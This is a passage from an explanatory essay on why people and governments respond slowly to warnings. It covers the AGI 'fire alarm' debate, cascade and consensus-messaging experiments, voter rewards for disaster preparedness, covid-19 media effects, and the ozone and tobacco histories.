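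He also thought people would keep feeling that AGI was far away until very late, because even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People outside the leading project know less than its members. Researchers also tend to judge a problem's difficulty by their current tools, though better tools may make it easy in a few years.

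At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had largely agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers, one of which was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that their confidence about the coming decades was not based on any worked-out model of progress. A survey he cited supports this. AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but a randomly chosen group who were asked about every *occupation* gave 121 years.

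Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine having the same beliefs about when AGI will arrive, but in a world where everyone else shares those beliefs and agrees on the right response. If acting now feels much easier in that world, uncertainty about the date was not what stopped them.

Part of his prediction has come true. He imagined future sceptics pointing out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) studied this disagreement by surveying 111 experts. But the disagreement doesn't show that the unworried experts are all waiting for concern to become socially acceptable. Some may have weighed the evidence and found it weak.

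Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in 2021 that people rarely have a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, even for fires, and often manage without one. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang, and the person sitting with calm actors still didn't leave. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, many growing nervous, but moved quickly once someone in a fire warden's vest told them to leave. Grace argued that if people sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable.

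She thinks that real alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, make a noise that nobody wants to sit through, and provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's own judgement. In schools and large buildings, an authority also backs them and will be annoyed with anyone who stays. Most of these effects can be stronger or weaker, so a survey of researchers or an unsettling demonstration can make it slightly easier to admit to being worried, even if it doesn't persuade everyone at once.

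Grace argues that groups usually work up to a response through conversation. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something. If the others take the question seriously, the next person to speak can express a little more worry, and the group gradually talks itself into or out of acting. She gives climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA and nuclear weapons as examples of dangers that people began to take seriously without any one moment when worry became respectable.

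Grace also came to doubt that fear of looking frightened is the main obstacle. In the seizure experiment, people held back even though the other supposed witnesses could not see them. Outside the laboratory, plenty of people voice alarm on thin evidence, especially when their own political side shares the alarm. She suggests that people may instead hesitate to walk out of a room because leaving looks like an invitation to follow, and it is painful when nobody does. The two explanations predict different effects if someone first says that they are probably being overcautious and will wait outside. Saying this admits fear, so it should make leaving harder if the obstacle is fear of looking frightened. But it also makes clear that nobody has to follow, so it should make leaving easier if the obstacle is the implied invitation. Grace expects it to make leaving easier, but that is her intuition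 rather than an experimental result.

She also asks whether the groups were wrong. The smoke was harmless, so in a narrow sense the people who ignored it were right. An experiment with a fake danger can show that people react less when others are present, but not whether they react too little or whether people on their own react too much.

Several readers objected to Grace's reply. One accepted that fire alarms rarely occur naturally but thought this made matters worse, because people then never acquire a way of knowing together that it is time to act. This reader cited covid-19, the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming as cases where the gradual process had failed. Another pointed out that most people have some experience of fire, so an alarm prompts a response they have already learned, but nobody has experience of a machine far more intelligent than people. A third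 questioned Grace's use of a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5%, noting that researchers who agree on that figure don't necessarily agree that the risk is serious.

A reader also questioned the evidence. Grace had quoted social media posts by people ignoring alarms, but the reader suggested that many of them had probably been through so many drills that an alarm meant very little to them. The reader had also looked for peer-reviewed replications of the 1968 experiment and found none. The filmed rerun is not a substitute, because it shows only the version with actors. The professor who ran it recalled that groups of real participants were slower too, but he and his colleagues never wrote it up.

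Grace and Yudkowsky disagree less than their essays suggest. Both think people respond less to danger when others are present, and neither expects a single event to settle the argument about AI. They differ on what an individual should conclude from this. Yudkowsky thinks anyone waiting for a clearer sign should stop waiting. Grace thinks people should correct for the influence of those around them and then go by the evidence, since the absence of an alarm is not itself a reason to act. Whether the gradual process she describes is good enough depends on how fast the danger grows, and she is not confident that it is. In a footnote, she says she suspects that the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late.

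### Copying and misjudging growth in the laboratory

People can follow one another into a mistake even when they don't care how they look. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt showed this in 1997, in the first laboratory test of information cascades. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked one of the urns at random. Six students then took turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was. Each student's ball pointed to the correct urn two times in three, as in the earlier worked example of a cascade. Students earned $2 each for a correct answer.

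In 56 rounds, the early announcements gave a later student good reason to ignore their own ball. A cascade formed in 41 of those rounds (73%). In some of these cascades, the majority was wrong, and students who had drawn the correct ball still went along with it.

Later experiments suggest that cascades are easier to escape than the theory implies. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments and found that the average participant went against their own evidence only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right. In theory, they should do so whenever it is more likely wrong than right. People who hold on to their own evidence this way earn less, but they help those who choose after them. When Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran longer sequences of choices in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), cascades repeatedly collapsed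 and formed again, and a reversal was more likely to move the group from the wrong answer to the right one than the other way round.

That is encouraging, but the urn in a laboratory experiment does not change. If a danger is growing, the correction may come too late for easy precautions to work.

People are also bad at judging how quickly a danger will grow, even with nobody else to mislead them. If an outbreak of 1,000 cases doubles every three days, it reaches 2,000 after three days and 32,000 after fifteen. Someone who sees the first 1,000 new cases and assumes the same number will appear every three days expects only 6,000 by then. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

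Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast studied how people in the United States perceived the growth in covid-19 cases in late March 2020, while the virus was spreading fast. In the first of three experiments, participants tended to mistakenly think of the growth as a straight line, conservatives more so than liberals. In the other two, the researchers instructed some people to avoid this error. Those people gave higher estimates of how fast the virus would spread, and this increased their support for social distancing.

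The correction is easy to give, and it changed what people wanted governments to do, at least on a questionnaire they filled in straight away. It works by making people more accurate about exponential growth. But no epidemic doubles forever, and someone who has learned to assume that every steep curve will keep rising will raise false alarms. The lesson also assumes that people already agree on what to count. With covid-19 they could count cases, but there is no equally obvious number for the danger from AI.

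### Telling people that experts agree

An obvious remedy for pluralistic ignorance is to tell people what others really think. Psychologists have tested one version of this many times by telling members of the public how many scientists agree about climate change. The public usually guesses too low. Agreement in the peer-reviewed literature that humans are changing the climate is between 97% and 99.9%, but in recent surveys in six European countries the average guess ranged from 65% in Britain to 71% in Ireland.

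Sander van der Linden and other psychologists proposed in 2015 that this misjudgement matters because perceived agreement acts as a "gateway belief". In their model, people who learn that nearly all experts agree become surer that the problem is real and caused by humans, and they worry about it more. These changes then lead them to support public action.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the widest test of the idea so far. The researchers randomly gave 10,527 people recruited online one of three messages. One said that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another added that 88% agree that it is a crisis, and the control message was about something else.

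The table shows the effects of the 97% message. The right-hand column, calculated from the effect sizes, gives the share of the control group who would score below the average person who read the message. This share would be 50% if the message had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Control group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
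| Belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

The message clearly corrected people's idea of what scientists think but barely changed people's own beliefs. It may have had no effect on worry, since the margin of error runs from −0.01 to 0.10. Telling people that scientists also see a crisis added nothing. Većkalov and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses with much the same pattern, in which consensus messages had a large effect on perceived agreement (0.56) and a small one on beliefs and worry (0.09 to 0.12). One of these, which also included other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

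The lack of an effect on policy doesn't refute the gateway model, because the model predicts that the effect will shrink at each step. About a fifth of the change in perceived agreement carried through to belief. If about a fifth of that carried through to policy, the final effect would be about 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take almost 40,000 people in each group, and this experiment had roughly 3,500. But such a small effect wouldn't matter much to a government deciding whether to act.

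The message worked better on people who trust climate scientists less, and on the political right, probably because these people had more room to change their views. Većkalov and colleagues had expected it to work best on people who trust climate scientists. The result goes against the common worry that telling sceptics about a consensus only hardens their views. But the sample was not typical of the 27 countries. About 68% of participants had a university degree, more than four in five lived in towns or cities, and the number of people per country ranged from 634 in Germany to nine in Lebanon.

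It is also hard to prove that each link in the chain causes the next. Experimenters can randomly choose who reads the message but not who changes their mind about the experts, and the people who do may have been ready to change their minds about the climate anyway. A 2018 experiment, *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, partly addressed this by pushing people's estimates of agreement in both directions. It told some participants, chosen at random, that 97% of climate scientists agree and others that only 63% do, and did something similar for the safety of genetically modified food. People's beliefs on both subjects moved with their estimates of scientific agreement.

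If lowering people's estimates of expert agreement also weakens their beliefs, an accurate message about a divided field could make them less concerned. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use consensus messages about AI, where there is no equivalent of the 97% agreement among climate scientists. Advocates could truthfully report either that most AI researchers see some chance of disaster or that many of them think it unlikely. Consensus messages would also spread a premature consensus just as well, because their effect doesn't depend on whether the experts are right.

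Little comparable evidence exists on AI. The closest recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and nobody gave a lower one. The study puts the odds in favour of a real shift at 512 to 1. Nine changes out of nine in the same direction would give those odds, so the result seems to rest on about nine people. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them.

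Afterwards, 96% of the attendees agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. But people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more concerned than most to begin with. The study also had no control group, and the audience heard arguments rather than a figure for how many experts agree, so it can't show whether a consensus message would work. The attendees became more confident in their views even when their estimates had not changed, which deserves a proper experiment. If that result holds, an event like this could make two people with opposite views more confident without bringing them closer to agreement.

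### From individuals to governments

Nearly all of these experiments measure what a person does or says within an hour, usually with little or nothing at stake. Participants can support a climate policy by ticking a box, but a government that adopts it has to find the money and face the people who lose by it. Participants also hear a single message, once, from someone they have no reason to distrust. Outside the laboratory, opponents reply, and they may cite real studies selected to support their case, as the propagandist did in the model based on the tobacco industry.

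Officials differ from students and online volunteers as well. Many already know what the experts think, so correcting their estimate of expert agreement would change little. British ministers in late 2020 had already seen how much harm delay could do and still put off a lockdown. Researchers have seldom studied such people directly. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that there is much less research on political elites than on the public or on AI experts. Even a good experiment on individual officials would leave out the parties, budgets and elections that determine which officials get their way.

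Experimenters can't randomly assign some countries to hear a warning and others not to, because there are too few countries and each watches what the others do. But they can sometimes find a natural experiment, such as two districts that suffered similar disasters but received different amounts of news coverage, and compare how voters and politicians responded.

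## Statistical studies of voters, politicians and the media

A politician who acts on an early warning has to spend money before anything has gone wrong. If voters reward this, even politicians who care little about the danger have a reason to act early, but if voters reward only help that comes after a disaster, an ambitious politician does better to wait.

### What American voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this with county records from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. For nearly every county, they combined data on the vote for the president's party, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Relief was mostly payments to people who had suffered losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness included flood control, earthquake planning and training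 for firefighters.

They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when it had received more money in the three years before the election. They compared each county with itself at other elections, which removes the effect of its permanent features, and allowed for national swings.

Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable benefit for the party. Its estimated effect was slightly negative, and given the margin of error, any reward from voters was at most about 15% as large as the one for relief. These comparisons can't entirely rule out that presidents sent relief to places where support for their party was already growing.

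Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Most of those 5 cents went to fire department grants that were largely about terrorism.

To estimate what this neglect cost, Healy and Malhotra checked whether counties that received more preparedness money later suffered less damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Because damage was far larger than spending, the savings exceeded the cost. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, while 0.105% of the $47 billion in damage was about $49.4 million, so each dollar spent saved about $7.37 within one cycle. When they added the savings in later years, allowing for interest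 and for the projects wearing out, the total was about $15 per dollar spent.

Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, a dollar of spending saved between $1.60 and $13 in the first cycle. These figures are averages, and if officials had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have saved less. But even the bottom of the range is more than a dollar, so the government was probably spending too little.

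Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations for voters' indifference to preparedness spending. Projects that a president started and finished within one term earned no more votes than others, so voters were probably not just crediting the wrong president. Larger projects did no better than small ones. The recipient did make a difference, since voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, which was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid out in the same way.

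### Whether voters notice prevention

Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't tell whether voters disliked preparedness or hadn't heard about it. Several later studies confirmed that relief wins votes but did not measure spending on prevention.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do want prevention. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Clear majorities even of Trump voters and people with little trust in government favored prevention. Prevention also kept its lead after people read ten arguments for relief.

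The first survey also described governors running for re-election. Some had increased spending on prevention or relief, and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Others had refused. Increasing prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. Increasing prevention spending raised the share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for relief.

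Both studies could be right. Survey respondents knew what the governor had spent, whereas real voters seldom do. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, but a grant for flood control may get no coverage. People might therefore want prevention but not reward politicians for it.

Supporting prevention in a questionnaire is also easy, so Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness on general election ballots, and voters approved nine (82%). Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of all the measures that legislatures put on these ballots. At that rate about eight of the 11 would have passed, so the result shows only that prevention is not unusually unpopular.

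Some of these votes also followed a disaster. In January 2005, experts called the weak levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Support was 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little from most of the work.

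Politicians may be misjudging what their voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, state legislators wrongly believe that their constituents care more about relief. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise preparedness efforts, and voters can't reward efforts that nobody publicises.

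There is some evidence that visible prevention can win votes. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million through Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote share between 1996 and 2000 by 1.9 points more in those communities than elsewhere. But FEMA did not choose the communities at random, and they may have differed in other ways.

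### Why voters might punish prevention they need

Publicity may not help if voters suspect the politician's motives. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a formal model in which voters are fully rational but do not know politicians' motives. The voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, but they re-elect these incumbents at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

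A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that of 100 towns, 90 have honest mayors and 10 have corrupt ones. One town in five needs a flood wall, but only a town's mayor knows whether it does. Honest mayors build a wall only if the town needs it. Corrupt mayors always build one, because the contractor bribes them.

| Mayor's choice | Honest mayors | Corrupt mayors | Share who are corrupt |
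|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a wall | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| Does not build | 72 | 0 | 0% |

By election day, the town has already paid for any wall, so voters only need to decide whom to trust with the next budget. A newcomer has a 10% chance of being corrupt. A mayor who built a wall has a 36% chance of being corrupt, and a mayor who didn't build one is certainly honest. Voters therefore remove every mayor who built a wall, including 18 honest ones who were right to build.

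Honest mayors can foresee this, and if they care enough about staying in office, those 18 stop building. Then only corrupt mayors build walls, so voters who see a new wall know that the mayor is corrupt and have even more reason to punish building. Everybody knows that some towns lack a wall they need, yet at least 90 of the 100 mayors win re-election.

Voters would do better if they could promise to re-elect mayors who build necessary walls, but they can't tell which walls are necessary. Suppose a trusted engineer publishes a list of the 20 towns that need a wall, and 18 of their mayors are honest and two are corrupt. If all 20 build, a mayor who builds is no more likely to be corrupt than a newcomer, so voters no longer have a reason to punish the honest ones. Public agreement among experts can protect a politician who acts on a warning, but only if voters know about the agreement and trust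 the experts.

It is unclear how much this suspicion matters in practice. When Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for preferring relief, the risk that officials would misspend prevention money scored only between "fair" and "good", below several other reasons. The governors described in their survey also gained support by spending more on prevention, although nothing in the descriptions hinted at corruption. Election records don't help much either, because if politicians avoid prevention for fear that voters will punish it, the records will contain few examples of such punishment.

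### How successful prevention hides the evidence for it

Even when politicians are honest and voters are attentive, prevention is hard to judge by its results, because people know how much a relief cheque helped them but don't see the flood damage that a levee prevented.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. If it is real and nobody acts, it will certainly cause harm within a year. A government takes a precaution that works nine times in ten, and no harm occurs that year. Beforehand, there was a 45% chance that the danger was real and the precaution would stop it, and a 50% chance that there was no danger. The probability that the danger was real is now 45 ÷ 95, or about 47%.

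People have therefore learned almost nothing from the quiet year. If they forget about the precaution, though, they will conclude that the danger was imaginary and the government wasted their money. The better a precaution works, the less people can learn from its success about whether it was needed, and a perfect one would leave the probability at exactly 50%.

Comparing protected places with unprotected ones can recover some of the missing evidence, as Healy and Malhotra did with preparedness spending. The comparison requires many places and many disasters, and the results may come too late to help anyone politically. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact on the same day in February 2001 that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where the programme received some of the credit for limiting the damage.

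Concern also fades between disasters. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection the top concern, though the two surveys asked different questions, which may explain part of the drop. The city had been through this before, after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the levees and planned to finish by 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

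Governments sometimes invest heavily in prevention, as they did in airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Passengers see this security every time they fly, and everyone remembers the kind of attack it is meant to prevent. Healy and Malhotra suggest that governments may even have given it too much attention, since politicians who follow voters' attention can overspend on vivid dangers as well as neglect less vivid ones.

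### Two programmes on one network

Most people hear about a new danger from the media, and different outlets may tell them different things. In *Misinformation During a Pandemic*, Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2020) measured the consequences by comparing two consecutive Fox News programmes, *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *Hannity*. The two programmes were the most-watched on cable news in the United States, with about four million viewers each per day. Before 2020 they had similar content and audiences, and both broadly supported President Trump's policies.

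Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity covered covid-19 very differently. Carlson was warning viewers by early February that the virus might be a serious threat. Hannity initially ignored it, then called it less worrying than flu and accused Democrats of using it against the president. He began to soften his tone around the start of March, and by the middle of the month the two programmes' coverage was largely similar.

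In April 2020, the researchers asked 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or older when they had started taking precautions, such as washing their hands more often or cancelling trips. Hannity's viewers changed their behaviour about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. But people choose what to watch, and those who preferred Hannity may have been less cautious to begin with.

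The researchers needed something that affected which programme people saw but was unrelated to their preferences. They used the time of sunset, which affects when people turn on the television in the evening. In some places people are more likely to turn it on in time for Carlson, and in others an hour later, in time for Hannity. This difference should matter a lot where Fox News is popular and very little where few people watch it, so for each county the researchers multiplied the predicted share of televisions that were on when *Hannity* began by the popularity of Fox's other programmes. They then looked only at the differences in viewing that this product predicted.

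A one-standard-deviation increase in viewing of *Hannity* relative to *Tucker Carlson Tonight* led to about 32% more cases on 14 March and 23% more deaths on 28 March. The method assumes that the combination of television habits and Fox's popularity affected cases and deaths only through what people watched. Nobody can prove this, but the combination was unrelated to many other local characteristics that might have mattered. The timing also fits, since the gap in coverage came first, a gap in precautions followed about two weeks later, and the differences in cases and deaths appeared after that.

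Bursztyn and colleagues used a model of how the disease spreads to show that an effect this large is plausible even though most people watched neither programme, because early in an epidemic each careless person can start a long chain of infections. The percentages apply to a time when the numbers were still small, with about 3,800 recorded deaths nationwide by the end of March. The effect on cases shrank from the middle of that month, so the figures don't measure how many of the pandemic's eventual deaths were due to television.

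The study also doesn't show whether Hannity did harm or Carlson did good, since it compares the two. If Carlson's warnings account for much of the difference, the study partly describes a success, because a host persuaded conservative viewers to act early on a danger that many others on their side were dismissing.

A Fox News spokesperson called the study "reckless and irresponsible" and its clips "cherry-picked", according to TheWrap's *Counties Where Hannity Viewers Outnumber Tucker Carlson’s Have Had More COVID-19 Deaths*. The spokesperson said the study almost completely ignored Hannity's warnings between 27 January and 26 February, including an interview with Anthony Fauci, the head of the government's infectious disease institute. Fauci said in the interview that the risk was low at the time but that things could get much worse.

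The objection somewhat weakens the study's description of Hannity's coverage, although the researchers also analysed the programmes' scripts by computer and had people rate them. It does less to explain the results for cases and deaths, which rest on viewing figures and health records. If Hannity's warnings had been as clear as Carlson's, something else would have to explain why places where more people watched his programme had more infections.

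Later versions kept the main result but interpreted it more cautiously. The June 2020 draft called misinformation a key mechanism, while a revised abstract refers to "contemporaneous information exposure". The final version, *Opinions as Facts* (2022, published in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2023), is about opposing "narratives". It reports that Hannity's viewers stayed at home less but concludes that this was probably not the main reason for the extra cases. It also cites two studies of Fox News as a whole. One found a clear effect on death rates, and the other found an increase that could have been due to chance.

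The final version also includes an experiment on why people trust such programmes. The researchers offered regular viewers of Fox News and the left-leaning MSNBC a reward for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of covid-19 cases on a particular date. For help, they could choose a clip from a straight news programme or an opinion programme. About 75% of Fox viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose the opinion clip, and raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference. A warning that appears only in straight news may therefore miss many people, even when they are looking for facts.

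### When the parties began to diverge

Democratic and Republican politicians in the United States also described the virus differently. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) studied tweets by members of Congress and measured polarisation by how accurately a computer could identify the author's party from a tweet's text and date. Polarisation peaked in mid-February, weeks after the first confirmed American case, and continued into March. Democrats mentioned the crisis more often and emphasised threats to public health and workers, while Republicans talked more about China and businesses.

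This method detects differences in wording, which are not always disagreements about the danger. If both parties thought the virus was serious but one worried about workers and the other about businesses, a computer could still tell them apart. Green and colleagues found that the public divided along similar lines, but politicians may have been following their voters as well as leading them. A later study, *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021), also found clear partisan differences in the tone of Congress members' posts about the virus, and the tone affected how widely the posts spread.

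Canada's parties did not divide in this way. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about covid-19 by members of parliament from the three main parties between January and late March 2020. Members of all three encouraged social distancing and handwashing, and no member called concern about the virus exaggerated in these tweets. But politicians paid relatively little attention to the virus until early March. Agreement between the parties may have made Canada's response easier once it began, but it didn't lead politicians to notice the danger sooner.

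### Dangers without a precedent

Voters in the American disaster studies knew the danger well. In 95% of Healy and Malhotra's observations, the county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more in damage in the previous three years. If people who regularly see floods and storms don't reward politicians for preparing for them, a politician can hardly expect more credit for preventing a harm nobody has seen.

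The surveys are more encouraging, because support for prevention did not depend on having lived through a disaster. But respondents were thinking of storms and epidemics, which they could easily picture and most accepted as real. Gilens and colleagues note that some climate policies meet strong opposition when people can see what the policies will cost them. Support for preventing an unfamiliar danger might be just as fragile if people disagree about whether the danger exists.

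A new danger also lacks the records that made these studies possible. Healy and Malhotra could estimate what a dollar of preparedness saves because floods recur in many places. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for a disaster that has never happened. Californians could learn from Katrina without being flooded themselves, but if the first disaster of a new kind affects the whole world, there will be no unaffected place to compare.

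The Fox News results probably apply only in part to technological dangers. Viewers who believed Carlson could immediately protect themselves and others by washing their hands or cancelling a trip. With many technological dangers, including most of those from advanced AI, a worried viewer can do little except pressure a company or a government, and the studies of voters suggest that this pressure often fails to produce early action.

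Party divisions could develop over almost any danger. The virus was too new to have a partisan history, yet the two American parties were talking about it differently within weeks. Canada's experience shows that this was not inevitable, but two countries are too few to show why they differed. For dangers this rare, most of the remaining evidence comes from individual episodes, in which historians can trace who gave a warning, who heard it and what they did next.

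## Historical cases of warnings heeded, ignored and mistaken

Protecting the ozone layer is the usual example of governments heeding a warning in time. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause cancer. In 1987, governments agreed to cut the use of chemicals suspected of destroying this ozone, before anyone had shown that the layer was thinning over populated parts of the world.

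### How governments came to protect the ozone layer

The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and they had passed the usual safety tests, but nobody had considered what they might do in the stratosphere.

In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. Stolarski and Cicerone knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, identified chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as one. CFCs don't break down in the lower atmosphere, so they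 drift slowly upwards until radiation splits them and releases their chlorine.

Although manufacturers and some scientists attacked the hypothesis, the US Congress passed a law in 1977 that let regulators restrict any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. This set a low bar for evidence, and in 1978 the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs. The European Community resisted controls for much longer. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick (2005), recalls coming across an official European instruction drafted on a French CFC manufacturer's letterhead.

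In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and monitoring but no controls, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed unbelievable. American and Japanese satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their software treated such low readings as errors.

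The ozone hole also showed that a danger can grow for a long time without any visible sign. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no detectable effect on ozone. Beyond that level, the springtime ozone collapsed. Anyone waiting for a small loss before worrying about a large one would have had no warning.

Formal negotiations began in December 1986 and took nine months (National Security Archive, 2024). In September 1987, 24 states signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

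### What scientists knew when states signed

Much of the science was still unsettled. According to Benedick, thirty years of measurements had found no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. The few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet radiation showed a decrease. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

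The proof came in March 1988, six months after the signing, when an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the Antarctic hole. The models behind the treaty had underestimated the damage. Governments later tightened the treaty repeatedly, expanding the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90.

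The ozone hole made ozone depletion urgent for the public, and Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* credits it with opening a "unique window of opportunity". It worked rather like Yudkowsky's fire alarm, by making it easier to act on a danger that many people already suspected. But it is hard to say how much the hole contributed to the treaty. It did not settle the science in time, and American regulators had acted years before anyone discovered it.

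Joint scientific assessments probably did more to bring the negotiators together. From 1984, about 150 scientists from various countries spent more than a year on a single review of the evidence, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick considers this shared review a precondition for the deal, because governments could no longer each rely on their own experts. He also forbade his delegation to exaggerate. Opponents within the Reagan administration suggested that people could simply wear hats and sunglasses. The ridicule this drew helped Benedick's side, and Reagan personally confirmed support for strong controls.

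In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls on CFCs. A spokesman for DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said that year that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *This Day in History*. In 1987 the company told Congress that the science was not conclusive. A company that doubts the danger may still prefer international rules, which also bind its foreign rivals, to national rules that do not.

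According to some accounts, DuPont changed sides because it already had profitable substitutes. Benedick says instead that the treaty's targets could not be met with the best technology available in 1987, and that companies began competing to develop substitutes after the signing, once they knew that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington, and the telephone company AT&T soon announced a solvent made from citrus fruit. Benedick had helped to write the treaty and had reason to stress its effects. Still, negotiators seem to have needed only a reasonable expectation that substitutes would be found.

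The treaty had large health benefits. Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action on CFCs prevented 20 million cases of skin cancer and 130 million cases of cataract.

### Tobacco and climate change

Smoking is the best-documented case of a long delay, because American lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents. In 1950, large studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the leading American companies met in December 1953 to plan a joint response, and the next month they said in newspaper advertisements that there was no proof smoking caused the disease. The top lawyer at one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately in 1963 that nicotine is addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress they believed it was not.

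The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress responded by requiring a mild warning on cigarette packets. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and that share took some forty years to halve. Governments adopted a global tobacco treaty only in 2003. Unlike the CFC producers, the tobacco companies had the advantage of millions of addicted customers, and they had no harmless substitute to sell. They used genuine studies selectively, as in the model of the propagandist, but they also used other methods.

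Other hazards have similar histories. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on 14 hazards traced when the first warnings came and how people responded. The agency concluded that officials had ignored even "loud and late" warnings. According to the report's preface, quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

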